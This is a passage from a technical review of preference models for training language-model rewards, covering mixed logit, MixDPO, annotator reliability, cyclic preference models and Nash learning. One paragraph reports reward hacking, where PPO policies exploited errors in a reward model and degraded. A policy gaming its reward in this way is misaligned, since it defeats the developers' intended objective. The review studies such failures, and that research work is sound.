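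However, the anchored models did more than copy their sources. The smaller DeepSeek judge scored 81.7% on RewardBench, while the 8-billion-parameter model it anchored on MultiPref scored 83.1%. The improvement must have come from the human comparisons or the base model, though a Bradley-Terry model might have benefited in the same way.

The anchors can also introduce the developers' own preferences. The DeepSeek scores weight completeness at 20% and conciseness at 10%. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the MultiPref audit, so these weights may partly settle a question that divided annotators.

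### Training a policy with spreads

Fang and colleagues also used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter policy. They measured quality with another reward model, UltraRM, on 500 held-out prompts. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses per prompt, the anchored rewards worked best, while the plain Gaussian and both Bradley-Terry rewards performed similarly.

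With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, however, the plain Gaussian reward and the one trained on majority votes degraded quickly, while the anchored rewards stayed stable. The researchers attribute the degradation to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. The plain Gaussian reward thus performed similarly to Bradley-Terry when choosing among finished responses, but was less reliable as a training target than Bradley-Terry with vote shares.

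Part of the reason could be that comparisons don't determine the reward's scale. If all the means and standard deviations double, the comparisons fit equally well and best-of-n picks the same responses. But in reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. Anchors fix the scale, which might prevent this even if the standard deviations are useless. Rescaling all the rewards to have the same variance before training would test this explanation.

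In the best-of-n test, choosing responses by a lower percentile of the anchored reward also gave better results than choosing by a higher one. This supports penalizing uncertain responses. But UltraRM gives each response a single score, so the test can't show whether the policy became better for people with different tastes.

### Correlations between chatbots

A full covariance model is more practical when the same options appear many times. Ameli and colleagues fitted one to about 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The data covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairings, and about 20% of the votes were ties.

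Estimating every correlation separately would take thousands of parameters. They instead gave each chatbot its own variance d and a short list of numbers λ, so that the variance of the difference between chatbots i and j is

d_i + d_j + ‖λ_i − λ_j‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the two lists. Comparisons between chatbots with similar lists are less noisy, so a small difference in quality produces a clearer winner.

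The researchers compared 30 versions of their model. Better handling of ties greatly improved the fit, cutting the error on tie rates from more than 10% to about a hundredth of its previous size. Including the covariance changed the rankings the most, mainly among weaker chatbots, while the top ones stayed in similar positions. But a different ranking isn't necessarily better, and the researchers credit the improved fit to the handling of ties.

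They also used the model to group chatbots into tiers, and note that the tiers closely followed the ranking. This is weak evidence that the correlations add information beyond the ranking, because the distance between two chatbots in this analysis was their score difference divided by its standard deviation, which already contained most of the ranking.

### Testing whether the model fits

Researchers can't easily use standard tests to check whether a Thurstonian model fits. Six options make 15 pairs, so picking a winner in every pair can produce 32,768 patterns of choices. In a sample of 303 students, most of these patterns never occur, so the usual chi-square test becomes unreliable.

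Cattelan describes two alternatives. Researchers can simulate many datasets from the fitted model and check whether the real one looks unusual, which takes a lot of computation, or they can test only how often each choice, and each combination of two choices, occurs. Some of these tests had been applied only to exam and questionnaire data, so it wasn't clear how many people the tests would need for paired comparisons. They also assume that everyone judges every pair, which annotators of language models almost never do.

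Win rates alone can still test simpler versions of the model. With independent Gaussian utilities, four responses to a prompt have six win rates and six unknowns, which leaves little to test. Five responses have ten win rates and eight unknowns, so a poor fit can be detected. If the correlations between utilities can also vary freely, there are always more unknowns than win rates. The model could then be rejected only if the win rates violated a general limit such as moderate stochastic transitivity, and a closer test would need several choices from each annotator.

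## Mixed random-utility models

Mixed random-utility models give each annotator their own scores and estimate how those scores vary across the population. They can learn that the annotators who dislike a response also dislike long answers in general, whereas the Gaussian reward models can learn only that people disagree about the response. According to Train's textbook, economists apparently first used a mixed random-utility model in 1980, to predict demand for cars.

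### An average over annotators

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and brevity. In mixed logit, each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but the weights w differ from person to person. Nobody can observe these weights directly. As Zhang, Ren and Li (2026) explain in *Logic-Logit*, a study of consumer choice, the model treats them as random draws from a population distribution. The probability that A wins is then an average over annotators:

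P(A beats B) = average over w of σ(w · (x_A − x_B))

where x_A and x_B list the features of the two responses.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators score A 2 points above B, and the other 40% score it 2 points below. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time, so the pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or 58%. A Bradley-Terry model with a single score for each response fits this rate with a gap of only 0.31, the same gap it would fit to one group with a weak preference for A.

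The difference shows when each annotator makes a second choice that divides the groups in the same way. In the mixed population, a person's two choices favor the same side 79% of the time. If everyone had a gap of 0.31, the two choices would agree only 51% of the time.

Mixing also weakens the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the earlier example, adding a second color of bus cut the car's predicted share from a half to a third. If half the travelers score the car 4 points above either bus and the other half score it 4 points below, the car's share falls only from 50% to 49%, because the two buses mostly compete for the same people.

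The weights often follow a normal distribution. A latent-class model instead assumes a small number of types, each with its own weights and its own share of the population.

Hierarchical Bayes estimates each annotator's weights as well as the population distribution. It uses the population distribution as a starting guess for each annotator, then updates that guess with the annotator's choices. Suppose the weight on brevity averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new annotator picks an answer one unit longer than the alternative. A model fitted to that choice alone would push the weight toward minus infinity. The hierarchical model's most probable weight is 0.40, which still favors short answers. After ten such choices, it is −1.24. The population distribution acts like the penalty on large leads described earlier, except that the data determine its center and strength.

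### Simulation and expectation-maximization

When the weights vary continuously, the average usually has no simple formula, so researchers simulate it. They draw many sets of weights from their current guess at the distribution, calculate the probability of the recorded choices under each set, and average the results. They then adjust the distribution to raise the logarithm of that average.

If the data includes annotator identifiers, researchers must multiply the probabilities of all of one person's choices under the same draw before averaging over draws. Averaging each choice separately would lose the correlation that distinguishes 79% from 51% in the example. Simulation makes the logarithm of the estimated probability slightly too low on average. With 16 draws, the error for one choice of A in the example is about 0.01, and more draws shrink it.

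Researchers can fit latent classes with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each class. In the 60/40 example, someone who picks A once has a 92% chance of belonging to the first class, which rises to 99% if they pick A twice. The second step refits each class's scores, weighting every annotator's choices by these probabilities, and updates the size of each class.

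Expectation-maximization DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, infers annotators' hidden types and trains a policy for each type, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also applies a version of expectation-maximization to DPO, and proves that the procedure converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. That point needn't be the best fit, so the result can depend on where the procedure starts.

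Researchers also have to choose the number of classes. Zhang, Ren and Li start with one class and repeatedly add the class that most improves the fit, then readjust all the shares. Each addition can improve the fit to the training data, even if the new class describes only noise.

### What the approximation theorem promises

McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL models for discrete response* that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model arbitrarily closely. The theorem depends on having suitable features and does not establish how much data is necessary, so it does not show that mixed logit is a universal remedy for disagreement.

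Suppose short, medium and long answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and length is the only feature. Someone whose weight on length is w chooses medium over short with probability σ(w) and medium over long with probability σ(−w). These probabilities add up to 1 for every w, so medium's two win rates, averaged over people, must also add up to 100%. But if everyone likes medium answers best, both rates should be close to 100%. No distribution of weights can produce such rates, although adding squared length as a second feature can.

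*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) shows that mixtures of linear scores can approximate every random-utility model only if, roughly, the number of features is at least the number of options minus one. Giving each option its own constant doesn't remove this requirement. The paper finds that many applied studies don't meet it, for example because they use two features for four options. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) also calls the restriction to linear scores substantive.

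Reward models often use thousands of learned features, so a few responses to one prompt will usually meet the condition. Finite data is the bigger problem. The theorem proves that a suitable distribution exists, but not that we could estimate it from a few thousand noisy labels or that it is the only one that fits. A population in which everyone has a gap of 0.31 matches the 58% win rate just as well as the two opposing groups do. McFadden and Train provide a test of whether a chosen distribution is adequate, but it can't recover differences that the data doesn't identify.

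### Cycles depend on the distribution of tastes

Mixed logit with normally distributed weights can't produce a majority cycle. If m is the average set of weights, the score gap between A and B follows a normal distribution centered on m · x_A − m · x_B. The normal and Bradley-Terry curves are both symmetric, so A wins more than half the time exactly when that center is above zero. Majority preferences therefore follow the ranking by m · x, which can't contain a cycle. Larger variances or correlations between the weights don't change this, and the same proof covers any distribution symmetric around its center.

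Latent classes don't have this limit. Here are scores for Condorcet's three equal groups:

| Response | Group ranking A-B-C | Group ranking B-C-A | Group ranking C-A-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A leads B by 2 points in two of the three groups and trails by 4 in the third, so A wins 59% of the time. The same is true of B against C and C against A. A normal distribution with the same averages would predict 50% for every pair. The latent-class model describes the annotators correctly, but developers who use the average score to reward a single policy would still treat all three responses as equal.

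### Different tastes or different consistency

An annotator who gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1 has the same priorities as one with weights of 4 and 2, but follows them less consistently. This difference is called scale heterogeneity. An annotator with weights of 2 and −1 also values accuracy but dislikes brevity, and this difference from the other two is called taste heterogeneity.

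It is hard to separate scale from tastes because choices reveal only the size of a score gap relative to the noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Swait and Louviere warned in 1993 that two groups' estimated weights can therefore differ even when their tastes are the same. Fiebig and colleagues responded in 2010 with a model that lets both scale and tastes vary. Hess and Train argued in 2017 that such models still can't separate scale from other reasons why a person's weights might rise and fall together. If a model allows only scale to vary, its estimate of scale will include the effects of those other differences.

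A model that can adjust only the scale of each group's scores can make a consistent minority look careless. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus brevity, but one group's scores are accuracy minus brevity. If the two features vary independently and by similar amounts, that group's choices have no overall relationship with the reward. The model would then set the group's scale to zero, as though its members had clicked at random.

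Marketing studies usually ask each person to make a series of choices because one choice can't show how that person weighs different qualities. If accuracy and brevity vary separately across the series, the choices can show that someone values accuracy twice as much as brevity, or that they dislike brevity. Even a long series can't distinguish someone who cares more about everything from someone who just chooses more consistently, so averaging people's fitted scores gives consistent choosers more influence.

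### MixDPO

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) apply mixed logit to DPO by letting its β vary. Let h be how much more the policy has raised the chosen response's log-probability than the rejected one's, relative to the starting model. DPO's loss is −log σ(βh) with a fixed β, while MixDPO's is

−log [average over β of σ(βh)]

Imai and colleagues tried two distributions for β. They estimated the average with 16 random draws for the LogNormal version and numerically evaluated an exact formula for the Gamma version. β is always positive in both, so the model assumes that everyone prefers the same response and that only the strength of the preference varies. It therefore can't represent the 60/40 population. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, saying that they model variation in strength and not direction.

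They trained two small language models on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's responses with those of the same model before preference training, using 425 test prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates:

| Dataset and model | DPO | LogNormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
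| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The 11.2-point gain that Imai and colleagues highlight is the Gamma version's lead over DPO on PRISM with Pythia. On HH-RLHF, the same version lost by 11 and 17 points. For the PRISM comparison, the appendix reports a gain of 5.3 points instead, with DPO at 58.7% and Gamma at 64.0%. DPO's score differs by 7.6 points between the two sets of results, which is more than many of the gains in the table.

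The appendix also includes a LogNormal version whose distribution stayed fixed during training. It scored 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, compared with 61.0% for the learned version at the main learning rate. MixDPO may therefore help even without learning how much people differ.

One possible reason is that MixDPO changes the shape of the loss. It averages over β separately for each comparison and ignores who made it, which replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a flatter one. If h is 50, DPO with β = 0.1 predicts that the favored response will win 99.3% of the time, while the Gamma version with its starting settings predicts 95.1%. A label for the other response gives a loss of 5.0 under DPO but 3.0 under MixDPO, so surprising labels have less influence. This might reduce over-fitting to mistakes, but it doesn't cap the lead that a single label can produce. At h = 50, when the label agrees with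 the lead, the gradient that increases the lead is about twice as large under MixDPO as under DPO.

Imai and colleagues also measured the preference margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions matched or exceeded DPO's average margin in every subgroup they examined, defined by age, gender, education, employment and type of conversation. The averages over comparisons and over subgroups both improved.

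A higher average margin is limited evidence of a better fit, because a model can raise it by becoming overconfident. If annotators split 60-40 and the model gives the favorite a lead of d, the average margin on new judgments is 0.6d − 0.4d, or 0.2d. This average keeps growing with d, even though the predictions get worse as d rises above 0.41. Held-out log loss or calibration for each subgroup would be a better test.

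The researchers interpret the learned variance of β as a measure of heterogeneity. It was generally highest on Community Alignment and lowest on HH-RLHF, even though HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness instructions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues showed can conflict. Halving every β while doubling every h leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the variance of β to a quarter, so the variance depends partly on how far training has moved the policy.

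Khorasani and colleagues tested the LogNormal version on HelpSteer3 and found no gain. With a reward model as the judge, it won 49.4% of 800 comparisons against DPO using a 1-billion-parameter model, and 48.1% using an 8-billion-parameter one. They used one random seed and didn't fully retune the method, so these results don't rule out a benefit.

In their own method, the scale varies between prompts. They first train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compare each policy's predictions on the remaining prompts with how strongly annotators preferred the winner. A small network then learns a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. Using held-out prompts makes it less likely that memorized labels will be treated as easy comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the full method beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when the scale was constant.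 The researchers caution that the varying scale may reflect prediction errors as well as annotators' uncertainty.

### Scale and reliability for each annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply a shared reward by a scale predicted from each annotator's age, education, location, familiarity with language models and other personal characteristics. They alternate between updating the reward and the scale because the loss is convex in each separately but not necessarily in both together.

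They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from the first turns of PRISM conversations. The scale was 0.28 higher than the baseline group's for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English added only 0.01. The researchers call this scale "rationality", but a high value could also mean that a group's tastes are close to the shared reward. Their formula allows negative scales, which would reverse all of a person's preferences. The formula can't describe someone who agrees with the majority about accuracy but not about length.

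Liu, Lu and Sun also calculated confidence intervals for the rewards and used them in best-of-n sampling. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound, instead of the highest estimated reward, gave a better score from an outside reward model in 17 of 20 comparisons. The benefit was small, and it did little to prevent over-optimization:

| Responses to choose from | Highest estimated reward | Highest lower bound |
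|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Both methods peak at 40 responses and then lose about 50 points. They use the same reward with varying scales, so the experiment doesn't test whether modeling those scales improved the reward. A comparison with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same data would test this.

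Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each annotator's reliability directly in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume every pair has a true answer, either one of the responses or a tie. For each annotator, a three-by-three table lists the probability of each answer they might give, conditional on the true answer. Expectation-maximization alternates between estimating the true answers and updating the tables. The method then drops pairs estimated to be ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

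The researchers added this method to DPO, IPO and SimPO and trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The baselines gave every annotator an equal vote. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses and the score adjusts for length, the method raised the score of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on MultiPref from 35.6% to 38.3%. With SimPO on HelpSteer2, the same model's score rose from 28.6% to 40.3%, but ordinary SimPO had trained badly there. Most of the other gains were smaller, and some results on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark got slightly worse.

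Part of the benefit may come from removing contested pairs. On MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29%. DPO scored only 36.1% when trained without the pairs that annotators felt least confident about, so removing low-confidence pairs doesn't by itself explain the gain. Removing the same number of pairs with the most evenly split votes would be a stricter test.

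Assuming one true answer is a serious problem when tastes differ. If 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the method can conclude that short answers are better and that the minority is reliably wrong. A minority vote for a long answer would then count as evidence for the short one. This could make the labels look cleaner while erasing the minority's preference.

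Some of the reliability scores are also over-fitted. Each table has six free probabilities, so an annotator who has judged three pairs has more parameters than labels. Huang and colleagues found that very low reliability scores on MultiPref came mainly from annotators who had made few judgments. A hierarchical model could reduce this over-fitting by pulling those scores toward the average.

HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgment of a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The estimated reliabilities of these grouped annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The differences might partly reflect which pairs received extra judgments, and they are weak evidence of any individual's reliability.

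### Adapting to someone new

A model could also infer a new person's tastes from a few examples, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study this in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, using a transformer that receives several of a person's past choices as input and predicts the next one.

They prove that one simplified transformer layer can't always predict a new person's choices correctly from binary labels, even with unlimited examples. The layer averages the features of the person's chosen responses relative to the rejected ones, then applies a fixed linear formula. But the average grows more slowly as preferences get stronger, so no linear formula can recover everyone's feature weights. They conclude that the labels contain too little information, which goes further than the proof. If the features vary enough, each set of weights produces a different average,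 so a nonlinear network could in principle tell people apart.

Response times can solve the problem for the simple layer. In the researchers' decision model, evidence drifts toward one response until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there sooner when the score gap is larger. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly twice the score gap. When the gap rises from 2 to 4, the average choice rises only from 0.76 to 0.96, but the ratio doubles from 4 to 8.

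The researchers tested this with GPT-2 on 42 people who chose between pairs of lotteries over food. They held out a small group of participants as a new type and gave the model 4, 8 or 16 examples of its choices:

| Examples | Familiar people, choices only | New people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6% | 58.1% | 63.3% | 60.5% |
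| 8 | 67.9% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

With 16 examples, response times cut the gap between familiar and new people from 4.4 percentage points to 0.5. This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than judging text. Participants had already rated every food, and the model received those ratings as features, so it mainly had to learn how people combine them. For text, response times would also depend on how long the answers are and how fast someone reads.

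### Unseen annotators and extra parameters

None of these studies shows that a mixed model over-fits less when it predicts unseen annotators' choices between language-model responses. Imai and colleagues and Liu, Lu and Sun held out comparisons but don't report holding out people. Huang and colleagues relied on AI judges, and Chidambaram and colleagues used simulated annotators. Sun, Xu and Wei held out people, but their participants chose food rather than language-model responses.

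For a single pair of responses, a mixed model predicts better than a single score only once it has data on the individual annotator. In the 60/40 example, a correct mixture gives a new annotator a 58% chance of picking A, as does a single score with a gap of 0.31, so both have an average loss of 0.68. After one observed choice, the mixture can update the probability that the annotator belongs to each group, and its average loss on a second, similar choice falls to 0.51. The loss would be 0.37 if the group were known. With three or more responses to compare, a mixture can also improve predictions for new annotators, as it does for Condorcet's groups.

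The extra flexibility can require many more parameters. Liu, Lu and Sun train a reward with 2,048 features on about 34,000 comparisons. A second latent class would add another 2,048 weights. Letting all the weights vary according to a normal distribution with unrestricted correlations would add about 2.1 million variances and covariances, roughly 60 for every training comparison. This helps explain why researchers often let only a single scale vary, even though that rules out most differences in taste.

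A good test would hold out whole annotators and compare the mixed model with a regularized Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels. It would measure prediction loss for each new person when the models are given zero, one, four and sixteen of that person's choices. Developers could use a separate group of held-out annotators to decide how many classes to keep. If adding a class improves predictions for the training annotators but not for this group, the class probably reflects quirks of the training annotators.

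## Models that allow cycles and context dependence

Thurstonian and mixed models still assume that every response has a utility each time someone chooses. Some newer models drop this assumption and directly score a pair or a whole set of responses. They can fit cycles and context effects that no set of utilities can produce, but this flexibility could also let them fit noise.

### Splitting a table into scores and cycles

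Suppose A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% and A beats C 73%. The log-odds are 2, 2 and 1. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe how to split any such table into two parts. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting 0 against itself. A's score is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. Whatever the score differences don't explain is the cyclic part:

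| Comparison | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Bradley-Terry can't represent the cyclic part, which favors A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. Its best fit here keeps the same three scores, so it predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time. The true figures are 88% and 73%.

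A cyclic part doesn't have to produce a cycle, as Singh and Davidov stress in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. In this example, A still beats both of its rivals. C would beat A more than half the time only if neighboring scores were less than 0.5 apart. Condorcet's three groups are the opposite extreme, where the scores are equal and the cyclic part is 0.69 in every comparison.

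A cyclic part does not show that any annotator's preferences are cyclic. A mixture of people with transitive rankings can produce one, within the bound of 2 described earlier. The choice of noise curve can also produce one. If Thurstone's Case V holds exactly, and A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, then A beats C 91% of the time. Converting these rates to log-odds leaves a cyclic part of −0.04, although a single score for each option describes the population perfectly.

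The cyclic part can have many more free parameters than the scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates but only n − 1 free scores. Ten responses therefore have 45 win rates and 9 free scores, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom for cycles. Two responses leave none, so a model trained on only two responses per prompt can learn about cycles only by generalizing across prompts.

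Balduzzi and colleagues used the split to predict games between Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Adding a two-number vector for each program corrected both. Some improvement was likely because the vectors gave the model up to 16 extra parameters to fit 28 win rates.

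### Vectors in place of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, brought this idea to language models with the General Preference Model (GPM). The network gives each response a vector instead of a score. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that A beats B are proportional to

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two predicted win rates always add up to 100%. Longer vectors add more terms of the same kind. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

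Vectors in this model normally have a length of 1. The formula then equals the sine of the angle from A to B, so each response beats those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. Placing A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees makes A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with a value of 0.87. Multiplying this value by 0.8 gives 0.69, which matches Condorcet's groups.

Some earlier models also allow cycles, because they read both responses together. But they need 2,016 readings to compare every pair among 64 responses, while GPM needs 64 because it reads each response once. The order of the two responses can also affect the earlier models' results.

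*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a limit of two-number vectors. If three responses form a cycle, they must be spread around the circle, so no fourth response can be less than half a turn behind all of them. The model therefore can't represent a response that beats everything in a cycle. The paper also claims that longer vectors can't represent such a response for every cycle. The argument for this is weaker, because the proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance. Training could choose different vectors, and the paper's four-number example shows how.

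Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to the vector formula:

log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

A response with a high enough score can then beat every response in a cycle. The two terms match the two columns of the table above only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" term also contained part of the ranking, and its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are. Researchers could fix this after training by subtracting the average vector for each prompt and moving the difference into the scores, without changing any prediction.

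### Results on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets of preference cycles from UltraFeedback, in which an AI rated responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while C beat A on helpfulness. After 50 passes through each dataset of 216 to 363 examples, GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry could not exceed 67%, because a ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

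Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that was better than the other three on every criterion. HRC and GPM with four-number vectors first learned that this response always wins, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with two-number vectors never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

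These experiments show that the models can learn cycles, but the researchers created every cycle by choosing which criterion applied to each pair. A model given that criterion could predict the same labels with one ordinary score per criterion. The results therefore don't show how often human preferences are cyclic.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Both teams also trained on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested the models on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues added RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four responses in most of its categories. GPM and HRC came in several sizes, and the table shows the best of each:

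| Benchmark and base model | Experiment | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang | 74.9% | 82.3% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang | 90.6% | 91.9% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | Huang | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
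| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | Huang | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

GPM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model with Gemma fell from the original 7.4 points to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained both models, mostly because their Bradley-Terry model scored higher. HRC leads the better of these two models by about one point throughout. Small design changes had effects of similar size. For example, removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 lowered the RewardBench 2 score of one Llama version of HRC by 1.0 point and raised that of another by 0.6.

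More importantly, these benchmarks test whether a model prefers good responses to bad ones, which a single score per response can do perfectly. Any real gain must therefore come from something other than representing cycles, such as easier training or the limits that both methods place on extreme predictions. Researchers could check this by training a Bradley-Terry model with the same limits and a similar number of outputs.

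The effects on policies were also mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter preference model, three rounds of training with GPM gave a win rate of 45.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.1% for Bradley-Terry. But the GPM policy's responses were longer, and after adjusting for length its win rate was 36.1%, below Bradley-Terry's 40.0%. Huang and colleagues report length-adjusted scores of 43.0% for HRC and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry with Gemma as the preference model, but 40.6% for both with Llama.

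Their best scores, 44.8% and 41.9%, came from a schedule that changes the weights of HRC's two terms between rounds. The schedule gives the cyclic term no weight in the first round, and in the third it still gives the score term almost four times as much weight as the cyclic term. Starting with more weight on the cyclic term did worse than keeping the weights equal. These results only weakly support the idea that the cyclic term causes the improvement.

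### What to aim for when no response is best

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no response beats both of the others, so "write the best response" isn't a usable goal. With Condorcet's groups, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. Training errors will usually put one slightly ahead, though, and policy training can magnify that lead. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that an equal mixture of the three would be better.

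The usual way to define such a mixture is with a game in which two policies each write a response and the one annotators prefer wins. *Nash learning* looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a KL penalty for each player. Without that penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

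Suppose three responses form a cycle in which A beats B by a margin a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c, where a margin is the win rate minus the loss rate. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to b, c and a, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the margins are equal, each response has probability one third.

When margins are unequal, the equilibrium can favor a response that Bradley-Terry would not rank first. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time. The margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the equilibrium policy produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. Bradley-Terry would rank A first, because A's average win rate against the other two is 60% and C's is 50%. But a policy that always produced A would lose to C more often than it won. Against the equilibrium mixture, A's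 large advantage over B is exactly canceled by its smaller disadvantage against C, which appears three times as often.

A maximal lottery doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their size. In the earlier 60/40 population, A beats both rivals, so the lottery always picks A, although 40% of annotators rank it last. It randomizes only when no response beats all the others. It handles near-copies well, because adding a copy of C can split C's probability but takes none from A or B.

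A policy that always moved toward whatever beats its current favorite would not reach the equilibrium, because it would go from A to C to B and back to A. The guarantees for the methods that Zhang's and Huang's teams used therefore apply to the average of the policies from every round, but the teams' benchmark results come from individual rounds. Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trains against a blend of the current and starting policies, and the final policy itself converges. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) presents a different training method aimed at the same equilibrium.

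If the cycle comes from three groups with different tastes, the equal mixture gives each group its first, second and third choice equally often. A policy conditioned on the user's group could give everyone their first choice.

### Four responses and one wrong assumption

A third or fourth response can mislead a reward model even when the preference data contain no cycles. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when training assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its example, the question is whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 answers in one short sentence, while GPT-4 adds some background. When annotators compare one response of each kind and a large majority prefer GPT-4's, the reward model correctly scores GPT-4's style higher. But if they choose from one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, the model can score GPT-3.5's style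 higher.

This happens because the three similar responses split the majority's votes. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the informative style and choose at random among its three responses. Each gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise response gets 30%. The multi-option version of Bradley-Terry therefore gives the concise response a higher score. This reversal occurs whenever the majority is smaller than 75%.

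| Data from the same annotators | Lead of the informative style |
|---|---|
| One response of each style | 0.85 |
| Best of four | −0.25 |
| Best of four, recorded as three wins | −0.25 |
| Full ranking of four, split into six pairs | 0.85 |

Splitting each choice into three pairs, in which the winner beats each of the others, doesn't solve the problem. A vote for the concise response produces three wins over the informative style, but a vote for an informative response produces only one win over the concise style. Full rankings avoid this imbalance if people who prefer the informative style rank the concise response last.

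The annotators in this example have fixed preferences that don't depend on context, so a mixed model with two groups could also correct the error. Such a model still can't produce the attraction effect described earlier.

### Models with context terms

Marketing researchers have built choice models for context effects. In 2011 Rooderkerk, van Heerde and Bijmolt proposed one that extends an option's ordinary utility with terms for attraction, compromise and similarity.

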